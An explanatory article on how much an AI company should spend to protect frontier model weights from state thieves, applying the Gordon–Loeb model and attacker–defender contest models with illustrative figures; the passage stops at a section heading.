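# Security investment against state attackers who will pay for frontier AI model weights

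## Why theft by a state changes the investment problem

Security investment against state attackers, a topic in the economics of information security, concerns how much an organisation should spend to protect an asset that a government wants for strategic reasons and will pay to get. Here the asset is the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the best of its time. The best-known formula for security budgets, which dates from 2002, does not account for how much the thief wants the asset. That omission does limited harm when the thief is an opportunist. But when a state wants one particular model, both the right size of the budget and what the budget can achieve depend on how much the state wants it.

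### What a thief gets from the weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns from large amounts of data during training. The model runs by using these numbers to calculate an output from each input. Because the weights contain what the model learned, anyone who copies the file and can run it has the model's full ability, even without understanding how the model works or how its makers built it.

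*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives rough costs for training a model and for running a stolen one. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either would also need the training data and the algorithmic improvements. Someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. Openly published models show that little else is needed, since anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines,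 as ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains.

A company cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot delete a file on a foreign government's servers, and the thief can copy that file at will. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Nearly all of the security budget therefore has to go to prevention, because guarding a model after it is stolen does not take its abilities away from whoever has the copy.

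### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. Their model needs four quantities. Let L be the loss from a successful theft, t the probability that someone attacks, v the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and x the extra security spending. (Notation varies: some presentations fold t into L. As Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, describes it, L is the loss conditional on a breach, with the probabilities kept separate, and L has that sense here.)

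With no extra spending the expected loss is t × v × L. Spending x lowers the success probability from v to S(x, v), and Gordon and Loeb put some conditions on how it falls. Each further dollar must help less than the one before, and enough money must bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. The firm then picks the x that minimises its total expected cost:

t × S(x, v) × L + x

It should stop at the point where one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

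A simple case shows where the famous ceiling on that spending comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S(x, v) = v × e^(−cx), where c is the productivity of spending. Write E for the initial expected loss, t × v × L. The best budget is then x* = ln(cE)/c, or zero if cE is below 1. As a share of the expected loss this is ln(cE)/(cE), which peaks at 1/e, about 37%, when cE equals e. The share is smaller when security is very productive, because a little money removes nearly all the risk, and when it is very unproductive, because little of it is worth buying.

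With illustrative figures of L = $1 billion, t = 50% and v = 80%, the expected loss is $400 million, and the firm should spend at most about $147 million.

Gordon and Loeb proved the same ceiling for two other families of curves and left open whether it held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not by constructing curves that meet all the conditions but have optimal spending of up to 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, optimal spending can be nearly 100%. Willemson started from a curve on which the success probability reaches exactly zero at some finite budget. The probability also reaches zero at a finite budget if a state attacker looks at the defences and gives up. The 37% rule is a fair guide for a broad class of curves, but there is no reason to expect it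 to hold when the attacker can give up.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the best budget for a given potential loss does not always rise with vulnerability (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). One of their curves, S = v^(αx+1), shows why. Spending that doubles the exponent cuts a 50% chance of theft to 25%, but it cuts a 99% chance only to 98%. A company that expects a capable state to get in almost regardless could put v = 99% into this curve and conclude that it should spend nothing. That conclusion depends on the choice of curve, and Willemson notes that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes any real system.

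### An opponent who reacts

Gordon and Loeb treat t and v as facts about the environment, like the chance of a flood, so the attacker does not respond to the firm's defences. This assumption is tolerable for opportunistic crime, where a thief who finds one company difficult can try the next, but it fails for a state. A state that wants a particular AI model has fewer alternative targets. It will try harder if the model is worth more to it, and it will look at the defences before deciding how much to commit. A stronger defence may provoke a larger operation or persuade the state to drop the idea.

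In the illustrative case above, the ceiling is $147 million whether the thief would pay $1 million or $10 billion for the weights. An analyst could raise t and v by hand for the thief who would pay more, but the new estimates would be out of date as soon as the company acted on them, because the state would adjust to the new defence.

The alternative is to model both sides. Each places its own value on the weights, and the probability of theft depends on what both spend. The defender moves first and the state responds after observing the defence, which economists call a Stackelberg game. This order of moves suits the problem fairly well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, concentrates on facilities, hardware and organisational capabilities that a company must plan years ahead.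 A state can study much of this before funding an operation, though it will rarely see everything.

Six symbols describe the game.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V | Willingness to pay | The most a state would rationally spend to obtain the weights for certain, given its alternatives |
| L | Defender's loss | What a successful theft costs the party that sets the security budget |
| x | Security spending | The money the defender puts into protection |
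| β | Exchange ratio | Dollars of effective defence that one dollar of security spending buys |
| d | Effective defence | The strength of the defence, in terms of the attacker spending that would give even odds of success; d = βx |
| a | Attacker effort | The money the attacker commits to an operation after seeing the defence |

A contest success function gives the probability of theft from the efforts of the two sides. The probability rises with the state's spending, a, and falls with d, which is defined as the value of a at which the probability is one half. The state weighs its expected gain, the probability times V, against a. The defender chooses its own spending, x, to minimize x plus its expected loss, the probability times L. If the state's best choice is to spend nothing, the outcome is full deterrence, and the smallest x that achieves it is the price of deterrence.

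To see the effect of V, suppose x = $100 million and β = 2, so that d = $200 million. A state that spends $200 million then has an even chance of stealing the weights. If V = $1 billion, that chance is worth $500 million to the state, far more than the operation costs. If V = $150 million, it is worth only $75 million, and no rational state would spend $200 million on it. The company's spending and its potential loss are the same in both cases.

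V and L need not be close to each other. L depends on who is setting the security budget. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm when someone compromises their AI systems, so a government that counted the harm to national security would start from a larger L than the company does. V depends on the state's alternatives, and is low even for a superb model if those alternatives are good. The state might train its own model, download an open one, or use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to capture some of its ability without its weights.

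The exchange ratio β is the least familiar of the six and probably the hardest to measure. Willemson ended by noting that security spending also raises the price of an attack, but that it is unclear how much each dollar the defender spends adds to the attacker's costs. Writing d = βx treats this ratio as constant, which is a simplification, since some measures surely buy far more protection per dollar than others.

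### What "attack cost" can mean

Discussions of weight theft use the phrase "attack cost" for at least three different amounts.

The cost of one attempt is what the attacker pays to try once. Nevo and colleagues describe an analyst who estimates that a way of running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. They warn that such figures mislead when the attacker is a state. States build tools and reuse them many times, so one more operation costs much less than developing the capability from nothing.

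The cost of likely success is the effort an attacker needs for a given chance of stealing the weights. This cost is d for a 50% chance and higher for a 90% chance. It depends on how well the weights are defended, whereas the price of a browser exploit is about the same whoever the target is.

The most a state would spend is V, and it depends on neither the tools nor the defence.

For a single theft, the three could easily be $500,000, $200 million and $1 billion (again, illustrative figures). A company that raises the cost of each attempt tenfold, to $5 million, may have achieved a lot against criminals. Whether the state stays away depends on how d compares with V.

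### RAND's tiers of attackers and protection

Most discussion of who might steal weights uses a scale from Nevo and colleagues. It classifies operations by the resources behind them, in five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) is meant to withstand attackers in the tier of the same number.

| Tier | People and time | Budget for the operation | Existing resources | Matching level of protection |
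|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money but real access | SL3: can likely thwart these |
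| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

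The scale is still widely used. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to set the size of its criminal groups, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates today's frontier companies at roughly SL3.

The levels do not translate neatly into the terms of a contest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that "likely" has no probability attached to it. On one reasonable reading, an attacker at the matching tier has worse than even odds, so a true SL5 system would have an effective defence d of more than $1 billion. That reading rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, which implies a high β in the contest. Others thought no system could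 ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation, which implies a β close to zero.

OC5, the tier that matters most for state theft, describes an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion for that one operation. The budget is a measure of the attacker's capacity, not of the value a state puts on the weights. The definition doesn't mention what the target is worth, and the budget would be the same if the target were a jet engine design. The figure seems to follow the size of the team. OC4's 100 people for a year on $10 million comes to $100,000 per person-year. If "years" means three, OC5 comes to about $330,000 per person-year, which is a believable cost for rarer people and better equipment.

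The $1 billion OC5 budget is not an estimate of V, the value of the weights to the state, which could be higher or lower. A state would not spend $1 billion to steal weights worth $300 million to it, but if they were worth $50 billion, it would have little reason to stop at $1 billion (both values are illustrative). Thiergart and colleagues adopt the OC5 attacker as the threat their standard must meet. They judge that states have strong incentives to acquire models capable of automating AI research, but they do not put a dollar figure on those incentives.

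## How an attacker's effort responds to value and to defence

Once a state has seen a company's defences, it has to decide how much to spend on getting past them. The decision depends on its willingness to pay (V), the effective defence (d) and the contest success function. The simplest such function in common use is

P = a/(a + d)

where P is the probability of theft and a is what the state spends. P is the attacker's share of the combined effort, so it equals one half when a = d, as the definition of d requires. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use this form for most of their work on the economics of conflict. They also describe a version that gives one side a built-in advantage, such as favourable geography. The exchange ratio β does that job here.

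### The attacker's best response

With this function, the state's expected payoff is

V × a/(a + d) − a

One more dollar of effort raises the probability by d/(a + d)², which is worth Vd/(a + d)² to the state. Each dollar is worth less than the one before. The state should therefore keep spending until the next dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens when (a + d)² = Vd. Its best response is

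a* = √(Vd) − d

The formula applies only while effective defence, d, is below the state's willingness to pay, V. The first dollar of effort returns V/d dollars, and each later dollar returns less. Once d reaches V, even the first dollar returns no more than it costs, so the state in this contest is fully deterred and its best choice is to spend nothing.

Putting a* back into the contest gives the chance of theft and the state's net gain:

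P* = 1 − √(d/V)

net gain = (√V − √d)²

In the earlier illustrative case, where V = $1 billion and d = $200 million, a state that spent $200 million had an even chance of success and a net gain of $300 million. Its best response is to spend about $247 million, for a 55% chance and a net gain of about $306 million. The two gains differ by only about $6 million, so a state that slightly misjudges its spending loses almost nothing.

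The chance of theft depends only on the ratio of d to V. If the weights become twice as valuable to the state, the company needs twice the effective defence to keep that chance the same. To hold it at 10%, d has to be 81% of V, whether V is $100 million or $100 billion. The state's spending grows more slowly than V. Against an illustrative defence of $1 billion, a state with V = $4 billion spends $1 billion and succeeds half the time, while a state with V = $100 billion spends $9 billion and succeeds 90% of the time.

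### Spending rises, then falls

The response to defence is less straightforward. The table gives the state's best response when V = $10 billion, again an illustrative figure.

| Effective defence, d | Attacker spending, a* | Chance of theft | State's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 90% | $8.1 billion |
| $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 70% | $4.9 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
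| $4.9 billion | $2.1 billion | 30% | $0.9 billion |
| $8.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 10% | $0.1 billion |
| $10 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the defence improves, the state at first spends more. Its spending peaks at $2.5 billion when d is also $2.5 billion, a quarter of V, and then falls to zero when d reaches $10 billion. The chance of theft and the state's gain both fall from each row of the table to the next.

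A company that strengthens its security may then face larger and better-funded operations. In this contest, the security spending has still helped, because the state is paying more for a smaller chance of stealing the weights. The size of an operation also reveals little about the strength of the defences, since a state that spends $0.9 billion could have a chance of success as high as nine in ten or as low as one in ten.

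A stronger defence makes the attacker's next dollar more useful when the attacker's odds of success are better than even, and less useful when they are worse. An attacker who is far ahead is nearly certain to succeed, so extra effort adds little unless a stronger defence puts the result back in doubt.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, analysed this behaviour in a wider class of contests. The defender divides money between protection from terrorists and protection from natural disasters, and the attacker chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to attack. They assume that an attacker who makes no effort does no damage and that enough defence can bring the chance of damage arbitrarily close to zero. Extra effort and extra defence both have diminishing returns, and defence lowers the return on the attacker's first unit of effort. The unit cost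 of effort never falls as the attacker uses more. They also assume that each side knows the other's values, costs and options, which is a strong assumption for espionage.

Under these conditions the attacker makes an effort only if the first unit is worth more than it costs, and stops where the last unit just pays for itself. How the attacker then reacts to more defence depends on whether defence raises or lowers the return on the next unit of effort. If it raises that return, Zhuang and Bier call effort and defence strategic complements, and more defence brings more effort. If it lowers the return, they are strategic substitutes, and more defence brings less. The mathematical test is the sign of the cross derivative of P, which in the simple contest is

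∂²P/∂a∂d = (a − d)/(a + d)³

The sign is positive when a is greater than d and negative when a is less than d. So a contest between the same two parties can escalate at one level of defence and de-escalate at another.

Zhuang and Bier illustrate the result with the function P = a/(10(a + d + c)). Here c is the security the target has before anyone spends money on it, and u, their counterpart of V, is what success is worth to the attacker. When effort has a constant cost per unit, the attacker's response takes one of three shapes:

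- If u is no more than 10c, the attacker never makes any effort, even against a target on which the defender spends nothing.
- If u lies between 10c and 40c, effort falls from the first dollar of defence and reaches zero at d = u/10 − c.
- If u is 40c or more, effort rises until d = u/40 − c, then falls, and again reaches zero at d = u/10 − c.

With c = 1 and u = 500, for instance, the attacker's effort starts at about 6, rises to 12.5 at d = 11.5, and falls to zero at d = 49. With u = 25, it starts below 0.6 and falls to zero by d = 1.5.

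This is the same as the simple contest, with u/10 in place of V and d + c in place of d. The 10 caps the chance of success at 10% however much the attacker spends. The attacker therefore weighs its costs against a tenth of the prize, which makes deterrence far cheaper. There is no obvious reason to expect such a low cap for model weights. The constant c is more useful, because even a careless AI company has some protection. A thief must at least find the right machines and copy a very large file from them, so a state that values the weights only slightly may never try to steal them.

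Zhuang and Bier also tried a version in which the cost of effort rises with its square. The first unit of effort costs next to nothing, so the attacker never gives up completely, although its effort falls towards zero as defence grows. A state with salaried hackers who have time to spare may face similar costs. A finite level of defence can fully deter a state only if the first step of an operation costs it something.

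### What a planner gets wrong by holding effort fixed

More defence directly makes a given operation less likely to succeed, and it also has an indirect effect by changing the attacker's effort. Zhuang and Bier point out that anyone who ignores the indirect effect will overrate defence whenever the attacker responds by trying harder.

In the simple contest, the true effect of a small improvement in defence is 1/(2P) times what a planner would calculate by holding the attacker's effort fixed, where P is the chance of theft. The planner's estimate is correct when P is 50%, but the true effect is about 56% of the estimate when P is 90% and five times the estimate when P is 10%.

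Suppose, with V = $10 billion as before, that the company raises d from $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion. The state responds by raising its spending from $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion, so the chance of theft falls only from 90% to 80%. If the state had kept its spending fixed, the chance would have fallen to 69%. Now suppose the company raises d from $6.4 billion to $8.1 billion. The state cuts its spending from $1.6 billion to $0.9 billion, and the chance of theft falls from 20% to 10%, compared with about 16% if its spending had stayed fixed. A weakly defended company will therefore get less from its first improvements than it would against an attacker with fixed spending, and if it stops there, it won't reach the range in which the attacker responds to stronger defence by spending less.

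This analysis assumes that the state has no spending limit. A state with V = $10 billion would want to exceed the $1 billion budget of RAND's OC5 tier for any defence between about $0.13 billion and $7.9 billion. If it can't, the chance of theft at d = $2.5 billion is 29% instead of 50%, and the company gets the full direct benefit of further defence because the state can't spend more in response. The cap doesn't make full deterrence any cheaper, though, because the state gives up only when even the first dollar spent on an attack would bring an expected gain of less than a dollar, and the cap doesn't change that gain.

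Zhuang and Bier offer their model for qualitative insight rather than as a basis for specific decisions, because its functions and parameters are hard to estimate. The same caution applies to these dollar figures. Effort still rises and then falls under many changes to the model, but the point at which it reaches zero is more sensitive to such changes.

### How much the contest rewards the bigger spender

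A more general contest raises both efforts to a power:

P = a^m/(a^m + d^m)

The exponent m controls how strongly the result depends on who spends more. Equal spending (a = d) gives even odds at any m. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call a contest with a low m noisy. As m approaches zero, the result approaches a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the higher spender becomes certain to win.

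The exponent m matters most for small operations. An attack that costs a tenth of d has a 24% chance of success if m is 0.5, 9% if m is 1 and 1% if m is 2.

Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, stressed that the contest's technology determines the shape of each side's response, which affects whether the first mover can pre-empt the other. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, give the best response for every value of the exponent m, and it differs sharply between values below and above 1.

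When m is below 1, the marginal return on effort rises without limit as effort approaches zero, so no finite defence stops all effort. With m = 0.5 and an illustrative V of $10 billion, a state facing a $10 billion defence still spends about $0.9 billion, for a 23% chance of success. If the defence rises to $100 billion, the state spends about $0.2 billion, for a 4% chance.

Cornes and Hartley think this is economically implausible, since it amounts to denying scarcity. They suggest adding a small constant, k, to effort before raising it to the power m, then subtracting k^m so that zero effort still has zero effect. The first dollar then has a large but finite return, and some level of defence again deters the attacker completely. This may not help a defender much, because in the example just given, if k is $1 million, the state gives up only when the defence reaches about $25 trillion. Whether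 full deterrence is affordable depends on how effective the first dollars of an operation are, which is about the hardest part of the curve to observe.

With m = 1, effort fades out smoothly at d = V, as before.

With m = 2, the state's spending drops abruptly to zero once d exceeds V/2. An attack is worth making only if V × a²/(a² + d²) is at least a, which means a² − Va + d² must be zero or less. When d = V/2, the only value of a that meets this condition is V/2, which gives the state even odds and a net gain of zero. When d is larger, no value does. So with V = $10 billion, the state's spending climbs to $5 billion as d approaches $5 billion, and then drops to nothing. The chance of theft is still 51% at d = $4.9 billion, but at $5.1 billion there is no attack. A company that watched only the attacker's spending as it raised d would therefore think its position was getting worse until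 the attack was deterred.

Cornes and Hartley's formulas also give the stopping point for other exponents. When m is above 1, it is d = V(m − 1)^((m−1)/m)/m.

| Exponent m | Defence at which effort stops | The same with V = $10 billion (illustrative) | Chance of theft just before effort stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | None | – |
| 1 | V | $10 billion | Near 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.53V | $5.3 billion | 33% |
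| 2 | 0.5V | $5 billion | 50% |
| 3 | 0.53V | $5.3 billion | 67% |
| Unlimited | V | $10 billion | Near 100% |

For every exponent m of 1 or more, the stopping point lies between half of V and V. A defender who reaches d = V is therefore safe for any such m, and knowing m exactly would reduce the effective defence needed by at most half. Falling just short of the stopping point makes little difference when m = 1, but when m = 3 the state still succeeds two times in three, so the exponent is important for the defender's optimal budget.

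Economists usually keep the exponent m at or below 1. As Skaperdas and Vaidya explain, this guarantees an equilibrium in which neither side has to randomise. The limit is mathematically convenient when both sides choose at once, but it isn't evidence about theft. An attacker who moves second has a best response at any exponent.

There are arguments for both high and low values of m for model weights. An attacker has to get into a network, reach the right machines and move a large file out, and gains nothing by completing only some of these steps. This suggests that small efforts are nearly useless and that m is above 1. But a modest bribe to the right employee might be enough to get the weights, which suggests that m is below 1. The first argument probably fits a well-run company better, since protection against a single corrupt employee is one of the main things its security budget would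 buy.

### Ratios and differences

In all the contests so far, the chance of success depends on the ratio of a to d. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which it depends on the difference:

P = 1/(1 + e^(k(d − a)))

The curve is S-shaped and steepest at even odds. The constant k, unrelated to Cornes and Hartley's constant, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with a lead in effort. Jia and colleagues explain the properties that single out each form. Multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number leaves their chances of success unchanged in a ratio contest, as does adding the same amount to both in a difference contest.

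The forms differ most for a target with no defence. Under the ratio form, any attack succeeds when d = 0, even one that costs a dollar. Under the difference form, a one-dollar attack succeeds only about half the time. More oddly, a state that spends nothing also has an even chance against an undefended target, and it keeps some chance at every finite level of defence.

Hirshleifer regarded this as an advantage. In war, a country that surrenders without a fight may still keep something, because the victor has to find and carry off the spoils. In one of the paper's examples, two rivals value a prize at 400 and 100. The first commits about 66, and the second does best by committing nothing and keeping its 6.7% chance of winning.

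Under the difference form, the attacker's best response rises dollar for dollar with defence and then drops to zero. With V = $10 billion and k = 2 per billion dollars (again, illustrative figures), a lead of $1 billion gives the attacker an 88% chance of success. The state spends about $1.4 billion more than d, and its chance of theft stays at about 95%, until d reaches roughly $8 billion and it gives up. Up to that point, better defence costs the state money but does not reduce the company's risk of theft. The finding that the chance of theft falls throughout holds for ratio contests but not for the difference form.

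The ratio form seems closer to the theft of weights, although the difference form has some points in its favour. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit fights on open ground with full information, and the difference form to suit those with refuges, poor information and tired or distracted victors. *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken, 2007), which applies both forms to infrastructure and computer systems, adds that the difference form can describe a target that is hardened by design or an attacker who is not fully alert. Espionage certainly involves poor information. But the difference form gives an attacker some chance of success with no effort, and a state does not usually obtain a secret model that way, except perhaps through an accidental leak. The basic difference form also gives a $100 million lead the same effect against a $50 million defence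 as against a $5 billion one, when it ought to count for much more against the smaller. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes later versions that can avoid this problem of scale.

The ratio form with a constant, such as Zhuang and Bier's c, seems the better choice. It gives a company that spends nothing some protection against a weak attack, and a state that makes no effort has no chance of success. Jia and colleagues interpret a constant of this kind as the effort of a third contestant, nature. If nature wins, neither side does, which in a theft means that the thief fails.

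Data will probably not settle the matter. Jia and colleagues report that the ratio form and two difference forms are practically indistinguishable in real contests, though their theoretical consequences differ greatly. Researchers also struggle to measure effort even in public contests such as sport and war, and intelligence agencies hide their effort.

Both basic forms assume that unlimited defence would bring the chance of theft to zero, which is questionable for a working AI model. Hausken notes that some targets must stay accessible to be of any use, such as a television station, where staff come and go and links to the outside world must stay open. Model weights kept on machines that answer customers' questions all day are a target of this kind. Hausken's variant for such targets leaves a fixed fraction of the undefended risk in place however much the defender spends. If that fraction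 were 2%, an operation that would succeed 95% of the time against undefended weights would still succeed 1.9% of the time against unlimited defence.

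## How much to spend when the attacker reacts

A company that can predict how a state will respond to its defences can allow for that response when it sets its security budget. In the simple ratio contest (m = 1), a state facing an effective defence of d steals the weights with probability 1 − √(d/V), and it stops trying once d reaches V. Since d = βx, a company that spends x has an expected total cost of

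x + L(1 − √(βx/V))

as long as x is no more than V/β. At that point the state gives up, so V/β is the price of deterrence, and the company gains nothing by spending more.

### The best budget in the simple contest

One more dollar of security removes (L/2)√(β/(Vx)) dollars of expected loss. The first dollars remove a lot and later ones remove less, so the company should keep spending until the next dollar removes only a dollar of loss, or until the state gives up. The last dollar before the state gives up removes βL/(2V) dollars. The best budget depends on whether that is worth paying for:

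- If βL is at least 2V, the company should pay for full deterrence, which costs V/β.
- If βL is less than 2V, the company should spend L²β/(4V) and accept a theft probability of 1 − βL/(2V).

Suppose β = 5, V = $10 billion and L = $8 billion. (These figures, and those in the other examples below, are illustrative.) Then βL, at $40 billion, exceeds 2V, at $20 billion, so the company should deter the state, which costs $2 billion. Spending only $1.8 billion would save $0.2 billion but leave a 5% chance of theft, an expected loss of about $0.4 billion.

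Now suppose the weights are worth $40 billion to the state, while L is still $8 billion. Deterrence would cost $8 billion, as much as the company would lose from the theft. The best budget is again $2 billion, but now the state responds by spending $10 billion and succeeds half the time. Someone who saw only the company's budget could not tell the two cases apart.

The table follows the best budget as V rises, with β = 5 and L = $8 billion throughout.

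| Willingness to pay, V | Best budget, x | Attacker spending, a | Chance of theft | Company's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 0 | 0 | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | 0 | 0 | $4 billion |
| $40 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | 50% | $6 billion |
| $80 billion | $1 billion | $15 billion | 75% | $7 billion |
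| $160 billion | $0.5 billion | $17.5 billion | 87.5% | $7.5 billion |

The budget rises with V to a peak of half of L, then falls. As long as deterrence is worth the cost, the company spends more to deter a state that values the weights more. Once V exceeds βL/2, deterrence costs too much, and partial protection also becomes less effective as V rises because the state responds with so much effort. The $4 billion peak is above the Gordon–Loeb ceiling of 37%, about $2.9 billion here, because an undefended company in this contest is certain to lose the weights.

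The table holds L fixed, which may be unrealistic, because a more capable model is probably worth more to a state and also does more damage if stolen. If V and L both rise tenfold, so do 2V and βL, and the comparison between them doesn't change. The defender's best budget also rises tenfold, and the chance of theft stays the same. For a given ratio of L to V, the decision to deter therefore depends only on the exchange ratio β, which has to be at least 2V/L. That minimum is 2 if a theft costs the defender as much as the weights are worth to the state, and 10 if it costs the defender a fifth as much.

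So growth in the value of AI models makes deterrence a bad investment only if V grows faster than the loss the defender counts, or if β falls as the defences get larger.

The best budget falls gradually in the lower half of the table because the exponent m is 1. With m = 2, the state gives up at d = V/2, so deterrence costs only V/(2β), but below that level of defence the state succeeds more than half the time, which makes partial defences poor value. With β = 5 and L = $8 billion, deterrence is the best choice until V reaches about $79 billion, when it costs $7.9 billion, nearly all of L. Above that value of V, the best budget drops suddenly to about $0.2 billion, with a 97% chance of theft.

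### An attacker who can keep trying

The same kind of jump appears in a model that starts from individual attacks. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, simplified a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates from RAND around 1951. The defender invests first. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make, each of which costs c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. If the attacker makes y attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

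1 − (1 − s)^y

Success is worth G to the attacker, so G takes the place of V. The attacker's expected gain is G times this probability, minus cy.

Ebel and Mitra treat y as a continuous quantity, so the attacker can make a fraction of an attempt. The first small amount of effort earns −G × ln(1 − s) per attempt and costs c per attempt. The attacker therefore stays away if

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

When an attempt costs little relative to the prize, this threshold is close to c/G, so an attempt is not worth making if its chance of success times the value of the prize is less than its cost. For a state that values the weights at $10 billion and can mount an operation for $10 million (the budget of RAND's OC4 tier), the threshold is about one in a thousand. A defence that stops 99% of such operations would not deter this state, because the remaining 1% chance of success is about ten times the threshold.

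Above the threshold, the attacker's spending rises and then falls as the defence improves, just as it does in the ratio contest. Ebel and Mitra compare the rising phase to an arms race. The attacker's spending peaks at G/e, about 37% of the prize, when the chance of theft is 63%. The attacker then cuts back, and stops when the defender has spent what Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence.

One of their examples has an initial vulnerability of v = 0.75, so that each attempt succeeds three times in four if the company spends nothing extra. Spending x lowers this to s = 0.75/(1 + x). The company's loss and the attacker's gain are both 10, and an attempt costs 1. The threshold is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095, and the company reaches it by spending

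0.75/0.095 − 1 ≈ 6.88

The attacker makes about 1.9 attempts if the company spends nothing extra, 3.7 attempts if it spends 2.15, and none if it spends 6.88. (A figure caption in the 2022 paper attaches the 6.88 to the peak of the attacker's effort. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, corrected this.)

Deterrence is the company's best choice in this example, even though it costs 69% of the potential loss. With the same numbers, the optimal spending under the Gordon–Loeb model is about 1.74. A planner who used that model would expect a 27% chance of theft, which is correct if the attacker tries only once. But this attacker would respond with about 3.6 attempts, raising the chance of theft to 69%. The company's total expected cost would then be about 8.6, compared with 6.88 for deterrence.

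If G rises to 100 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 0.01 and deterrence costs about 74, over seven times what the company stands to lose. Smaller budgets also cost more than they save, because each dollar removes only 13 to 16 cents of expected loss, compared with $1.33 to $1.56 up to the point of deterrence when G = 10. The company therefore does best to spend nothing extra, even though the chance of theft is then 99%.

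The change between these two cases is fast. By Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the best budget climbs to about 9.4 at G = 13.3 and is back to zero by G = 15.6. Gordon and Loeb's budget stays at 1.74 throughout, because their model doesn't contain G. Ebel and Mitra emphasise that the one-sided model generally gives too small a budget, which is true for moderate values of G, but the budget it gives is too large when the attacker is eager enough.

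The defender has three possible policies, which Ebel and Mitra call "all in", "some" and "none". A small change in the starting conditions can switch the best policy from one to another. In an example where the loss and the gain are both $100,000, each attempt costs $10,000 and spending reduces vulnerability along Gordon and Loeb's second curve, the switch comes at an initial vulnerability of about 80%. A company at 79% should spend about $90,000 on deterrence, while one at 81% should spend nothing.

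Ebel and Mitra attribute the jump to the attacker's reaction. In their model, the attacker tries hardest against middling defences, so a modest improvement to a very weak system draws more effort. The improvement still lowers the chance of theft, but not by enough to cover its cost.

The jump is easier to see in terms of effective defence. The attacker spending that gives even odds is d = c × ln 2/(−ln(1 − s)), and the attacker gives up when d reaches about 0.69V. Below that level, the chance of theft is

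1 − d/(0.69V)

This is a straight line, whereas the chance in the ratio contest falls steeply at first and then levels out. If β is constant, each dollar of security spending removes the same amount of expected loss, βL/(0.69V). So the company spends enough to deter the state if βL exceeds 0.69V, and otherwise spends nothing.

With β = 5 and L = $8 billion, the three contests give quite different advice:

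| Contest | Deterrence is best until V reaches | Budget at that point | Best budget if V = $40 billion | Chance of theft if V = $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | $20 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 50% |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | $79 billion | $7.9 billion | $4 billion | 0 |
| Independent attempts | $58 billion | $8 billion | $5.5 billion | 0 |

The cost of deterrence differs by no more than a factor of two between these contests. Whether deterrence is worth buying varies much more, because that also depends on how well the company would do by spending less. The simple contest is the most favourable to spending less than deterrence requires. If deterrence is worth buying there, it is also worth buying in the other two contests, so an analyst can be fairly confident in that result. If the simple contest favours spending less, the analyst should check the other two before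 accepting the result.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

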